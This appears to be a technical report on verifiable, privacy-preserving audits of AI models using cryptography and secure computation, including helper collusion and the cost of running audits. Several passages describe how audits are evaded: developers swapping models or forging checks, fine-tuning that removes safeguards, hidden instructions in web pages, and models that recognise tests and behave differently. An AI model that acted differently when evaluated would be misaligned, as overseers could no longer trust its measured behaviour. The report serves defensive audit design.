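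*Committed SAE-Feature Traces* addresses this by having the provider commit to a record of the model's internal features in each session. The verifier later opens randomly chosen parts of the record. A provider could still cheat by running the advertised model in parallel to produce the record, but it would have to pay to run both that model and the substitute. This removes the motive for a company that swaps models to save money. It would be a weaker deterrent for a developer that wants to hide a dangerous ability, since that developer might willingly accept the extra expense.

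Zero-knowledge proofs offer stronger evidence because they can show that the committed weights produced a given answer. According to Zhou and colleagues, the zkLLM system produces each such proof in under 15 minutes for models with up to 13 billion weights. Proving every answer would take too long, but the developer could commit to all its answers and prove a random sample. If 1 percent of the answers came from another model, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Those 300 proofs would take up to 75 hours of computing time, and a swap that affected one answer in a million would probably go undetected.

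With attested hardware, customers can check that every answer came from the audited model. The service would run in a secure enclave that hashes the weights it loads, compares the hash with the public commitment and signs each answer. Zhou and colleagues cite a slowdown of less than 7 percent for most language-model requests on Nvidia's Hopper chips. But this protection needs the provider's cooperation, as does every cryptographic or hardware method among the 50 defences they reviewed. An auditor could make that cooperation a condition of the audit.

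### What the commitment leaves out

The weights are only one part of the service people use. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions, filters block some questions and answers, and tools let the model search the web or run code. An audit of the weights alone can overstate the risk if a filter would have blocked the dangerous answers, or understate it if tools give the model abilities it otherwise lacks.

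The audit could cover some of these parts. A system prompt is a short text, and many filters are small models, so the developer could commit to both and the audit function could apply them. Web pages and tool outputs are harder to include because they change constantly. They can also affect what the model does, since attackers hide instructions in pages that a model is likely to read.

Customers can also alter the weights if the developer lets them fine-tune the model on their own data. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment by Qi and others, who removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples for less than $0.20. Even fine-tuning on harmless data made the model less safe. Each customised version is a new model that the original audit doesn't cover.

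The same is true of every update. A public log could list the commitment for each version and the dates it was in service, so anyone could see which versions an auditor had tested. The developer and auditor would still have to agree how large a change requires a new audit, because changing even one weight completely changes the commitment.

### How secure computation changes the model

Even with an honest developer, the model inside the secure computation may differ from the deployed one. Wang and colleagues, for example, retrain each network with a penalty that keeps its numbers within the range of the polynomial that replaces ReLU. The penalty lowers accuracy. To recover it, they start the polynomial network from the original ReLU network's weights and train it on the original's full set of probabilities as well as the correct labels.

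The table shows the percentage of images that each version classified correctly, without encryption:

| Network and image collection | Original with ReLU | Polynomial, penalty only | Polynomial, full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.8 | 65.6 | 69.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 75.8 | 70.5 | 75.8 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 93.4 | 91.3 | 93.4 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 74.2 | 72.0 | 74.0 |

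Running the networks under secure computation cost at most another 0.5 percentage points.

These are good results for image classification, but two networks with equal accuracy can behave differently. If each gets 69.8 percent of images right, their mistakes could fall on entirely different images, and exactly one network would then be right on 60.4 percent of them all. Learning from the original's probabilities makes such a large difference unlikely on ordinary images, but the accuracy figures alone can't rule it out.

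Retraining could change how a model handles rare requests while barely affecting its overall accuracy. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous and the retrained model handles every such request differently, its accuracy changes by at most 0.01 percentage points. Unusual requests may also be the most likely to push a network's numbers outside the polynomial's range, because the training penalty applies only to the training examples. Wang and colleagues didn't test language models or dangerous requests, so their results don't show whether these problems occur.

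Retraining also undermines the commitment, because the polynomial network has different weights from the deployed one and would fail a check against the deployed model's commitment. The developer could commit to the retrained version separately, but the auditor would have no proof that it came from the deployed model or that the developer hadn't made it safer during retraining. The cleanest solution would be for the developer to sell the polynomial version itself.

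Other systems avoid retraining. *Mosformer*, by Cheng, Xia and colleagues, runs existing BERT and GPT-2 models with three computing parties, at most one of which may be malicious. For difficult functions such as reciprocals, it scales the hidden number into a narrow range and looks up the result in a table of fewer than 4,096 entries. The weights stay the same apart from rounding, so one commitment could cover both the audit and the live service if everyone uses the same rounding rule.

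Small errors remain. Cheng and colleagues found that they raised GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, from 37.5 to 37.6, or 0.3 percent. A faster version, which uses shorter numbers in some layers, raised it to 38.4, or 2.4 percent. The errors can also improve a result. On a test of sentence similarity, the faster version of BERT scored 87.0, compared with 86.1 for the original.

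Perplexity is also an average, here over Wikipedia articles. A small error can change an answer completely if two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, because everything after that token may differ. If rounding changed one token in 1,000, about 18 percent of 200-token answers would diverge at some point. Most of the new answers would probably be as good or bad as the old ones, but a model that had narrowly refused a request could end up helping, or the reverse.

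### A proposed paired test

An auditor could measure these differences directly by giving both versions of the model the same questions. The following procedure is a proposal, and no published audit appears to have used it.

The developer commits to the original model and to the version adapted for secure computation. The auditor then supplies a set of questions it is willing to reveal, including many dangerous requests. The developer runs both versions on these questions without encryption, which is fast because ordinary software can reproduce the adapted version's rounding and approximate functions. To catch false reports, the auditor picks 50 questions at random and repeats them in the secure computation and on the live service.

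The auditor should compare the answers pair by pair. For example, with 2,000 dangerous requests, the results might look like this:

| | Adapted version helps | Adapted version refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Original helps | 60 | 40 |
| Original refuses | 10 | 1,890 |

The original helps 100 times and the adapted version 70 times, so a secret audit of the adapted version would understate the risk by 30 percent. If each version had helped in 40 cases where the other did not, the totals would have matched even though 80 answers had changed. If the auditor found no differences in 3,000 pairs, it could be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 requests of that kind gets a different result.

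Filters or a system prompt on the live service could also cause differences, so the auditor would need access to the service without them for this test.

### Models that recognise a test

Even if a developer enters the right weights and runs them exactly, the score may mislead because the model behaves differently when it detects a test. No cryptographic check can reveal this, since the computation is correct. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

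Current models show signs of recognising tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of a model's internals that showed such signs in about 26 percent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in under 1 percent of real conversations. Some models also write in their reasoning that they may be in a test, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the frequency of these remarks as a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, because a model may do so without mentioning it.

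The evidence on how much suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the dangerous tasks where it seemed to suspect a test and in 39 percent of the others. But the paper finds no systematic effect on outcomes, and one model noted that it was probably in a simulation and carried out a hazardous instruction anyway. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and others in which voiced suspicion had little effect. It also reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

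Secure computation can make it harder to tell whether a model has recognised a test, because an auditor who receives only a total score can't read the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion. The audit function could instead include a probe that counts how often the model's activations suggest that it has recognised a test. It could also try to suppress the recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes work by Hua and others, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its activations so that it behaved as it did with real users. This adjustment only adds fixed numbers to the activations, so the parties could make it without exchanging messages. But the auditor would need activations from the secret model to find the right numbers.

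## Choosing the helper, and what collusion would expose

The helper knows every mask in the audit, and the developer and the auditor both see every masked value. If the helper shares the masks with either of them, that party can read the other's secrets. The tag check can't catch this, because sharing the masks doesn't change any numbers. The audit's security depends heavily on who the helper is and what keeps it independent of the two parties.

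### The non-collusion assumption

Wang and colleagues state the assumption as a limit on the attacker. The attacker can either take over all but one of the computing parties and make them break the protocol in any way, or read everything the helper knows while the helper keeps following the protocol, but not both. In an audit with two computing parties, the security proof covers a malicious developer, a malicious auditor or a curious helper, but only one of these at a time.

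Even without a secret agreement, the no-collusion assumption fails if a hacker copies files from both the helper and the auditor, if one company hosts the servers of both, or if the helper taps the line between the two parties. The parties can guard against tapping by encrypting their messages to each other with a key the helper doesn't have.

Most earlier work on MPC treated all corrupt parties as working together. *Outsourcing Multi-Party Computation* (Kamara, Mohassel and Raykova, 2011) defined security against corrupt parties that don't collude, and gave reasons why collusion may be unlikely: it may be illegal, too expensive or physically impossible, the parties may have conflicting interests, or separate attackers may be unable to break into the same system. *P²RAG* (2026) cites two products that rely on parties not colluding. The messaging app Signal runs a recovery service on secure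 enclaves from different manufacturers, and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase divides trust between its server and the user's device.

Separating the helper from the auditor helps more when their failures are independent. Suppose each has a 2 percent chance of a serious break-in during a year. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of both in the same year is 0.04 percent. If both run the same software and one flaw lets hackers into either, that chance could be close to 2 percent.

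### If the helper works with the auditor

In the multiplication example, the developer hid its weight of 7 under the mask 20, and the auditor saw 27. If the helper tells the auditor the mask, the auditor subtracts it and gets 27 − 20 = 7. The developer sends all its masked weights at the start of the audit, so if the helper shares the other masks too, the auditor can recover every weight in the model the same way.

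A colluding helper could give the auditor a billion masks by sending only the key it shares with the developer, which is typically 16 bytes long. The helper generates the masks from that key, so the auditor could recreate them. The agreed limits on the output, such as the 10 bits of a total score, would then no longer protect the weights.

The developer would probably not notice the collusion, because the run would look normal, the tag check would pass and the score would be correct. The first sign might be a copy of the model turning up somewhere else.

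### If the helper works with the developer

The mask of 33 turned the auditor's input of 5 into 38. If the helper shares the mask with the developer, the developer can subtract it to recover the 5, and can recover every test question the same way. It can then train its next model on those questions.

The developer could also forge tags if it had the secret key α, which the helper knows because it deals out the tags. In the example, 17 is the only key that turns the mask 20 into its tag 37 modulo 101. A developer that knows α can announce 88 instead of 85, add 51 to its result in the tag check, and pass every time instead of one time in 101.

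Forged tags would also defeat the check on the committed weights if the same helper deals the tags for that step. When the developer entered 5 in place of the committed weight of 4, the parties opened 51 instead of 61. With the key, the developer could announce 61 anyway and adjust the tag to match. It could commit to the deployed model, enter a safer one and pass both checks. The forgery would also fool a regulator that joined the computation as a third party, because the regulator's share of the key protects it only while the full key is secret.

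### A dishonest helper acting alone

Wang and colleagues describe the preprocessing as error-free, but this is true only because they assume the helper is honest. The parties don't check what the helper sends.

Suppose the helper deals out shares of 57 as the product of the masks 20 and 33, when the correct product is 54. It also deals out the matching tag, 60 instead of 9. The developer and the auditor then follow the protocol exactly and get a masked product of 88. Its tag, 82, is correct for 88, so the check passes even though the hidden result is 38 instead of 35.

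The helper can't see the 35 or the 38, but it knows it has added 3. If it does this at a multiplication that feeds directly into the score, it can raise the score by 100 points without knowing the score. A developer could arrange this with the helper before the audit and exchange no messages with it during the audit. A helper that wanted to harm the developer could add errors in the model's early layers to turn its answers into nonsense.

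The helper could also cheat in the final step, because the tag check covers the masked output but not the mask that the helper releases afterwards. If the helper gave the mask as 47 instead of 50, the parties would subtract it from the masked output of 85 and get 38 instead of 35. The helper could also give the mask to only one party, which would break fairness, or to neither.

The parties could make such cheating risky by testing the helper before they enter any secrets. For example, the helper could prepare 20 complete batches of random material, each with its own tag key and a commitment to the output mask. The parties would pick 19 at random, have the helper reveal the keys behind them, and recalculate everything it should have sent. They would use the remaining batch for the audit. A helper that corrupted one batch would have a 1 in 20 chance of escaping detection, and one that corrupted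 more would always be caught. The commitment would stop the helper from changing the output mask at the end. This proposal is based on a common technique called cut-and-choose, and it would make the helper do 20 times as much work.

The parties can't run the same test after the audit, because revealing the keys behind the batch they used would let the auditor unmask the weights.

### A leak years later

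Collusion can also happen after the audit. If the helper keeps its keys and the auditor keeps the masked weights, anyone who gets both can recover the model, even if the two leaks are ten years apart. That might be a hacker, a former employee or a company that buys one of the organisations. An eavesdropper could also record the encrypted traffic and wait for a way to break the encryption.

Old weights are usually worth less than new ones. At the pace of progress Bucknall and colleagues cite, the computing power needed for a given performance falls to an eighth in two years. But a model that was dangerous enough to audit may still be dangerous, and an auditor may want to reuse its secret questions for years.

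Deleting data offers some protection against collusion. *HELP*, a study of servers that supply two parties with secret random numbers, assumes limits on an attacker's abilities only until the servers have erased those numbers. In an audit, the weights stay safe if either the helper destroys the masks and the keys that generate them or the auditor destroys the masked weights. The developer should ask for both because it can't verify either, since copies may survive in backups and a 16-byte key is easy to keep.

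### Candidates for the role

AI audits have no central body like the dark-pool operator that Karmakar and colleagues had in mind. The developer and the auditor also each fear a helper that is close to the other.

**A cloud company** would have the necessary computing power. Wang and colleagues argue that making it the helper requires no more trust than people already place in a cloud operator. In an audit, that argument applies only to the developer, which takes little extra risk if it already runs its model on the company's machines. The auditor would have to trust a company that supplies the developer and may own part of it. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. A cloud company without such ties would be better, but many of the largest ones sell to AI developers, invest in them or compete with them.

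**A government institute** can offer secure premises and staff who are legally bound to secrecy. In many audits, though, the institute would be the auditor, so it couldn't also be the helper. If a private firm is the auditor and the institute is the helper, the developer may worry that the government will order the firm to hand over the masked weights.

**A rival developer** has the expertise and the machines, and little reason to help a competitor pass the audit. But it has more reason than anyone to want the competitor's weights, and it would learn the size of every layer even if it did the job honestly. If developers regularly act as helpers for one another, each also has a reason to be lenient.

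**A non-profit** has the least to gain from the weights or from a false score, if neither side funds it. But it is likely to be short of resources. If it rents machines from a cloud company, that company may be able to read the masks, and the auditor would again have to trust the developer's supplier.

**A hardware module** has no interests of its own, but somebody designs it, makes it and keeps it in a building.

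A non-profit or public body that has its own machines and no stake in either party seems the least bad choice of helper. It would need funding for equipment that stands idle between audits, which several developers and auditors could share.

### Proposed conditions for the helper

The conditions below are proposals, not established practice. Both parties should approve the helper and split its fee, which should be fixed in advance and paid whatever the result. The helper should disclose its investments, major customers and donors, and any staff it shares with either party.

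A contract could forbid the helper to share masks or keys, require it to report any request for them, and make it liable to both parties. Such penalties deter only people who expect to be caught, and collusion leaves no trace in the protocol's records. Rewards and legal protection for employees who report collusion may therefore matter more than inspections. A court or a security agency may also be able to order disclosure, although Kamara and colleagues list the law among the barriers to collusion. If the helper and the auditor are in different countries, no single government can easily compel both.

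The helper's machines should be separate from those of both parties, with different administrators, hosting companies and login systems. *Don't Eject the Impostor* (Brüggemann, Schick and colleagues) suggests two kinds of separation for a helper in private inference. The company that owns the model could run the helper in another location or hire another company to run it. In an audit, the first arrangement would give the developer all the masks. The second would be little better if the developer alone chose and paid the other company.

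As soon as the parties have signed the result or a run fails, the helper should delete its masks and keys, and the auditor should delete the masked weights. The helper could keep its keys in a hardware module that never exports them, which would make it harder for an employee to save a copy.

### Protocols that tolerate a dishonest helper

Contracts and separation make misconduct less likely, while some protocols can detect it. Brüggemann and colleagues compare four related three-party protocols, two of which they designed themselves. In each, two evaluators do most of the computing and a helper prepares random material. At most one of the three may be malicious:

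| Protocol | Who may be malicious |
|---|---|
| ASTRA | Nobody |
| AUXILIATOR | The helper |
| SOCIUM | One evaluator, fixed in advance |
| SWIFT | Any one of the three |

AUXILIATOR detects a lying helper but assumes that both evaluators follow the protocol. In an audit, one of the evaluators would be the developer, whom the auditor has good reason to distrust. SOCIUM would suit an audit in which everyone agreed that only the developer might cheat, but the developer would have to trust the auditor to follow the protocol. SWIFT fits best because nobody has to say in advance who might cheat, but it needs the most communication of the four.

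One way to catch a lying helper is called triple sacrificing. The parties use up one set of random numbers to check another. Suppose the helper has dealt the false product 57 for the masks 20 and 33, and a second, correct set in which 4 × 6 = 24. The parties draw a random number, say 10, and calculate this on their shares:

10 × (57 − 20 × 33) − (24 − 4 × 6)

The result is 0 if both products are correct. Here it is 10 × 3 = 30, because 20 × 33 is 54 modulo 101. The second set hides the first during the calculation, so the parties learn that a product is wrong without revealing 20 or 33. The helper could make two errors cancel only by guessing the random number before dealing the sets, which works one time in 101. With arithmetic modulo a power of two, the parties need extra digits for this check, as they do for tags.

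The parties in Wang and colleagues' protocol could perhaps add a similar check, but someone would have to prove it safe against a malicious developer.

None of these protocols protects against collusion. *MPCLeague* (2021) describes related designs in which the servers that help with preprocessing receive every share of each mask, so they can calculate the mask. If such a server colluded with an auditor, they could recover the weights by the same subtraction as before.

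Kamara and colleagues reverse the role of the helper, which they call a server. The two parties agree on random numbers that the server never sees. One party uses them to scramble the entire computation, and the server works through the scrambled version. A malicious server learns neither the inputs nor the output and can't change the result. A stronger version of the protocol also withstands malicious parties. But if the server colludes with a party that knows the random numbers, the two can unscramble the other party's secrets.

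### Several helpers or three equal servers

Splitting the helper's job among several organisations would make collusion harder. This is easy for ordinary random numbers. If three helpers each supply a number and the parties add them up, the total stays secret as long as one helper keeps its number secret. *HELP* accordingly requires only one honest server when the others only eavesdrop, but it requires a majority of honest servers if some may actively cheat.

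The products of masks are harder to split. Suppose two helpers build the mask 20 from 12 and 8, and the mask 33 from 30 and 3. The parties need shares of (12 + 8) × (30 + 3). The first helper can calculate 12 × 30 and the second 8 × 3, but 12 × 3 and 8 × 30 each combine a number from each helper, so the helpers would have to run a secure computation of their own to prepare for the main one.

*MPClan* (2022) describes protocols that use several helpers and are secure as long as fewer than half of all participants are corrupt. With five participants, three compute and two help, and security holds even if any two are corrupt. An auditor that bribed one helper would therefore learn nothing from it. But the audit would need a third computing party, perhaps a regulator.

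A third party can also join as an equal instead of a helper. *3 Party MPC* (2024), a draft internet standard that has since expired, describes a method that splits each secret into three pieces and gives each of three servers two of them. For example, the weight 7 could become 44, 12 and 52, which add up to 108, or 7 when numbers wrap around at 101. One server holds 44 and 12, another 12 and 52, and the third 52 and 44. No server can work out the weight alone, but any two together hold all three pieces and can recover it.

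If the developer and the auditor run two of these servers, the third can collude with either party to expose the other's secrets. The method offers more protection when three outside organisations run the servers, and the developer and the auditor only submit shares and receive the result. The auditor would then have to corrupt two organisations to get the weights. But two of the organisations could also collude to steal the developer's weights without the auditor's help.

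### Doing without a dealer

The developer and the auditor can do without a helper by generating the random material together. Each then holds only a share of the masks and of the tag key, and there is no third party to bribe. But the preprocessing takes much longer, and its security depends on how hard it is to solve the mathematical problems behind tools such as homomorphic encryption and oblivious transfer.

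One-time keys for functions such as ReLU are especially hard to generate this way. *Actively Secure Two-Party Function Secret Sharing with Dynamic Cross-Phase Verification* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) presents VeriFSS, a method in which two parties, one of whom may be malicious, jointly generate each key and then check that it computes the right function. In tests, the checks caught every instance of six kinds of tampering with key generation or outputs.

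The seventh kind makes the check fail only if a particular secret binary digit is 1. In 200 trials, the check failed in exactly the 105 where the digit was 1. A developer that tried this and wasn't caught would know that the digit was 0. The leak is small and the attempt is caught about half the time, but an auditor would have to account for the leak when deciding how many failed runs to allow.

Without a helper to hold back the output mask, the parties also lose fairness, so a developer might see a bad score and abort. An auditor that worries more about collusion than about aborts may still prefer to go without a helper, especially if both parties commit to their inputs and the auditor publishes every attempt.

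### A hardware module as the dealer

In the VIGOR-DFA system, Xue and colleagues give the dealer's job to a small protected module next to the graphics processor in each party's machine. The two modules confirm each other's identity, agree on a key, and generate masks, triples and one-time keys locally. They also run the tag checks and release each output only after its check passes. The rest of each machine, including its operating system and graphics processor, may be malicious.

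This removes the outside organisation, but Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the design "relocates trust to the modules rather than removing it". A module that has checked a masked value also knows the mask, so it can work out the secret. In an audit, the module in the auditor's machine could therefore read the developer's weights, and the module in the developer's machine could read the auditor's questions.

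The security proof doesn't cover physical attacks on the modules. Without a trusted counter, it also doesn't cover rollback, in which someone resets a module to an earlier state so that it uses the same masks twice. These are serious gaps for an audit, since each party would have the other's secrets inside a chip on its own premises. The parties could keep both machines at a neutral site, but they would then have to trust whoever guards it. VIGOR-DFA doesn't guarantee fairness either, and its performance figures come from a model based on an earlier accelerator.

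The modules' manufacturer could also build in a back door. In *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware*, Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues reduce this risk by spreading the dealer's work over three enclaves from different vendors in each of two servers. The enclaves generate the one-time keys by a secure computation among themselves, so an attacker that controls one vendor's enclaves in both servers doesn't learn the keys. The code inside the enclaves is under 1,300 lines, short enough for both sides to inspect. Nawaz and colleagues assume that the two servers follow the protocol, so an audit would need to add tags or a similar defence against a malicious developer.

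## Time, data traffic and the tests that fit

Even with a trustworthy helper, an audit is useful only if it finishes in a reasonable time. Published running times range from under a second to many minutes per answer, partly because researchers measure different things. To interpret a published time, an auditor needs to know the model's size, the network's speed, whether the protocol withstands malicious parties, and whether the time includes preprocessing.

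### Measured running times

The helper-assisted protocol of Wang and colleagues comes closest to the audit described so far. With two parties, it classified one ImageNet photograph using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, in 61.7 seconds on a fast network (10 gigabits per second, 1-millisecond delay) and 113.2 seconds on a slow one (100 megabits per second, 100-millisecond delay). Both times exclude preprocessing, and all the parties ran on one server that simulated the networks. The two best earlier systems without a helper took 324 and 417 seconds on the fast network.

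The participants sent 70 megabytes in total, which takes less than a tenth of a second at 10 gigabits per second, so most of the 61.7 seconds was probably spent on computation. Wang and colleagues leave the use of graphics processors to future work, so there may be room to reduce that time.

For language models, the best measurements with malicious security come from Mosformer, the three-party system of Cheng and colleagues. On a 1 gigabit per second network, one pass of GPT-2 base (about 124 million weights) over 64 tokens of text took 39 seconds online and 274 seconds of preprocessing. Without the protection against malicious parties, these times fell to 10 and 160 seconds. With a faster network of 5 gigabits per second, the malicious-secure version took 17 seconds online and 55 seconds of preprocessing.

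Systems in which a dealer hands out one-time keys are faster online, but the keys take up a lot of space. Xue and colleagues modelled a malicious-secure system of this kind on Shark. They calculated its figures from results for semi-honest systems, for example by multiplying the key volume by 2.2. In their model, a single BERT-base query of 128 tokens needs 37.6 gigabytes of keys. At 1 gigabyte per second, delivering them takes 37.6 of the query's 43.9 seconds. For LLaMA2-7B, which has 7 billion weights, the keys grow to 563 gigabytes and the total time to 661 seconds.

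*PUMA*, first released as a preprint in 2023, is an older benchmark for models of this size. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2025) report running LLaMA-7B among three semi-honest parties in just under five minutes per token, with an eight-token question.

| System and model | Protection | Online time, fast / slow network | Preprocessing, fast / slow network | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper protocol, AlexNet | Malicious, two parties and helper | 62 s / 113 s | Not counted | 70 MB online |
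| Mosformer, GPT-2 base, 64 tokens | One malicious party of three | 39 s / 99 s | 274 s / 673 s | 37 GB |
| Mosformer, BERT-base, 128 tokens | One malicious party of three | 59 s / 143 s | 548 s / 1,339 s | 72 GB |
| Shark type (modelled), BERT-base, 128 tokens | Malicious, two parties and dealer | 6 s / 93 s | 38 s / 537 s | 38 GB of one-time material |
| Shark type (modelled), LLaMA2-7B, 128 tokens | Malicious, two parties and dealer | 98 s / 424 s | 563 s / 8,043 s | 563 GB of one-time material |
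| PUMA, LLaMA-7B, 8 tokens | Semi-honest, three parties | Under 5 min, fast only | None | About 2 GB per later token |

"Fast" and "slow" mean different speeds in different rows. For the Shark-type system, the preprocessing column shows only the time needed to deliver the material.

Three systems published in 2026 improve on earlier ones. LightShark performs 1.49 to 2.69 times better than Shark and needs two-thirds less communication for BERT-base, according to Zeng and colleagues. FuseFSS, by Ma and colleagues, runs 1.24 to 1.50 times faster than SIGMA, the leading semi-honest system with a dealer, and its keys are 20 to 24 percent smaller. *SMASH*, by Lv, Zhang and colleagues, presents a malicious-secure system that is up to 18.9 times faster than earlier ones and sends up to 103 times less data. Its main advance is that communication grows in proportion to the number of parties instead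 of the square of that number. This would help if regulators joined the computation, but it matters less with two parties.

### What the survey of 62 systems found

SMASH and the helper protocol both use an earlier system called MD-ML as a baseline. SMASH's best speedup over earlier systems is 18.9-fold, and the helper protocol's best over MD-ML is 6.8-fold. These figures come from different models and test conditions, so their ratio doesn't measure the relative speed of the two protocols.

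Das and colleagues found that this problem affects almost the whole field. They compared 62 systems for running transformers privately, published between 2022 and 2026, which gives 1,891 possible pairs. Only one pair matched on all eight points they required for a direct comparison, including the protection offered, the kind of model and the resources counted. That pair matched only because one team had rebuilt the other's system, and even those two papers differ on whether to include the user's own preparation in the total time. In 1,422 pairs, the systems rely on different assumptions about the parties or how they might behave.

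Most of this work also assumes better behaviour from the parties than an auditor can rely on. Of the 62 systems, 55 assume semi-honest parties, four allow for malicious ones, and Das and colleagues could not classify the other three.

The largest model run under full cryptographic protection had 0.34 billion weights in 2022, 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024. That maximum has not grown since, while public models have passed a trillion weights. Das and colleagues left two larger models out of this count. One has 16.4 billion weights but uses only about 2.8 billion for each token, and the other has 70 billion but was only partly encrypted.

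To estimate the requirements for larger models, Das and colleagues fitted curves to the published results. SIGMA's key material, for example, grows in proportion to the number of weights raised to the power 0.72. A model with 70 billion weights is 5.4 times as large as one with 13 billion, so it needs about 3.4 (5.4^0.72) times as much key material, or 1.4 terabytes instead of 419 gigabytes. The table shows their projected times per token. BumbleBee combines MPC with homomorphic encryption, and NEXUS uses homomorphic encryption alone.

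| System | 7–13 billion weights (published) | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA, online only | 23–38 s | 115 s | 6.4 min |
| PUMA | 2.7 min | 27 min | 2.6 h |
| BumbleBee | 14 min | 2.3 h | 13 h |
| NEXUS, 32 questions at once | 52 s | 7.6 min | 44 min |
| NEXUS, one question | 28 min | 4 h | 23 h |

For a model with 405 billion weights, the time per token ranges from about six minutes to almost a day. The shortest time excludes the delivery of 4.9 terabytes of keys, which would take about 70 minutes at 9.4 gigabits per second. All four systems are semi-honest, meaning they assume that every party follows the protocol, so an audit, which must guard against cheating, would take longer.

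The projections are rough. A curve fitted to SIGMA's three smaller models predicted the running time of the 13-billion-weight model to within 8 percent. But a 405-billion-weight model is 31 times the size of the largest model measured, and a system might run out of memory or need different settings long before reaching that size. Das and colleagues themselves treat the results as order-of-magnitude estimates, and estimate that private inference on a model with 70 billion weights takes 1,000 to 100,000 times the resources of ordinary inference.

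### A budget for 1,000 questions

Suppose the auditor has 1,000 questions for a model with 7 billion weights. At PUMA's five minutes per token, answering them in sequence takes about 3.5 days with one-token answers and 4.8 years with 500-token answers. Das and colleagues use a lower figure of 164 seconds for each token after the first, which would shorten the second estimate to 2.6 years.

The Shark-type system modelled by Xue and colleagues is newer and allows for malicious parties, so it is a better basis for an audit:

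| Basis | Time per token | 1,000 one-token answers | 1,000 answers of 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA, semi-honest | 5 min | 3.5 days | 4.8 years |
| Shark type, material already delivered | 98 s | 27 hours | 1.6 years |
| Shark type, including delivery | 661 s | 7.7 days | 10.5 years |
| Shark type, including delivery, slow network | 8,467 s | 98 days | 134 years |

If LightShark's improvement over Shark held for a model of this size, the 27 hours would fall to between 10 and 18. The one-time check of the weights against the developer's commitment would add about 12 hours, at the rate measured for Arc.

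It is reasonable to treat delivery of the helper's material separately, because it can happen weeks before the audit. The helper could send the material on hard disks. A thousand queries need 563 terabytes, which would fill about two dozen of the 24-terabyte disks now on sale. Each party would have to guard its disks, because its material must stay secret from the other.

The estimates for 500-token answers are probably too high because they assume that the model reprocesses 128 tokens for every token it writes. Ordinary software stores intermediate results and processes only the new token, and Das and colleagues describe 2026 systems that do this under encryption. In principle, this could make each later token about 100 times faster, so 1,000 long answers would take about six days instead of 1.6 years. The actual saving may be much smaller. PUMA took just under five minutes to process eight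 tokens and produce the first new one, but each later token still took 164 seconds. Nobody appears to have measured the saving for a 7-billion-parameter model with malicious security.

**Batching** means running many questions through the model together so that their data travel in the same messages, which reduces waiting time on slow networks. Xue and colleagues report that checking every opened value doubles the number of message exchanges, which adds 39 seconds to a BERT-base query when each exchange takes 70 milliseconds. That implies about 1,100 exchanges in total, or 93 for each of the model's 12 layers. At the same rate, a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers would need about 3,000 exchanges, or three and a half minutes of waiting per token. In a batch of 128, the questions would share this wait, and 1,000 one-token answers on the slow network would take about 2.5 days online instead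 of 4.9. On the fast network, the wait is only about 0.15 seconds, so batching saves little. Batching doesn't reduce the one-time material on either network, because every question needs its own masks.

**Parallel runs** divide the questions among several sets of machines. Ten sets would cut PUMA's 3.5 days to about eight hours. Parallel runs also speed up tests with long answers, but the test still takes at least as long as its longest answer, because a model has to finish one token before it starts the next. Even with a separate set of machines for each of the 1,000 questions, 500-token answers at five minutes per token would take about 42 hours.

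Adding machines shortens the audit but does not reduce the total work or traffic. In *Beyond Latency*, Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) compared several methods on the same hardware and found that most of the monetary cost of MPC comes from sending data, because cloud companies charge by volume. They add that preparing keys in advance can hide the delay but does not avoid the expense. At an assumed 5 cents per gigabyte, sending the material for 1,000 one-token answers would cost about $28,000. Computing is much cheaper. At the study's rate of about $0.001 per second for a machine with one graphics processor, running two machines for 27 hours would cost about $200.

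The auditor can also ask fewer questions. With 100 questions instead of 1,000, the time and data traffic that depend on the number of questions fall by 90 percent. The margin of error on a score of 70 percent rises from about 3 percentage points to 9, which may still be precise enough to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

The survey's projections for larger models need adjusting to include protection against malicious parties. In the figures used by Xue and colleagues, this protection raises LLaMA2-7B's online time from 23 to 98 seconds and its one-time material from 256 to 563 gigabytes. If SIGMA's projected time and material rose in the same proportions, 1,000 one-token answers from a 70-billion-parameter model would take about six days online and need 3 petabytes of material. A 405-billion-parameter model would take 19 days and need 11 petabytes, which would take another four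 months to deliver at 1 gigabyte per second. These estimates combine two uncertain extrapolations, but they suggest that a short multiple-choice audit of a very large model would be possible, though a huge undertaking.

### Which tests fit

The table applies these figures to different kinds of test. It assumes one set of machines and, for the 7-billion-parameter model, a fast network with the material already delivered.

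| Test | Approximate time | Fit today |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 photographs, AlexNet | 17 hours (31 on a slow network), plus preprocessing | Good |
| 1,000 one-token answers, GPT-2 base | 3.6 days, including preprocessing | Good |
| 1,000 one-token answers, 7 billion weights | 27 hours | Possible but expensive |
| Probe on 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, 7 billion weights | 27 hours | Possible but expensive |
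| 1,000 answers of 500 tokens, 7 billion weights | 6 days to 1.6 years | Poor |
| One agent task of 100,000 tokens, 7 billion weights | Months | None |

Small classifiers suit this method best. Companies use models of this size to read medical scans or recognise faces, and a fairness audit of one needs only a single number. The smallest ones are fast even on a slow network. Wang and colleagues ran LeNet, which recognises handwritten digits, in less than two seconds per image, so 1,000 images would take about half an hour.

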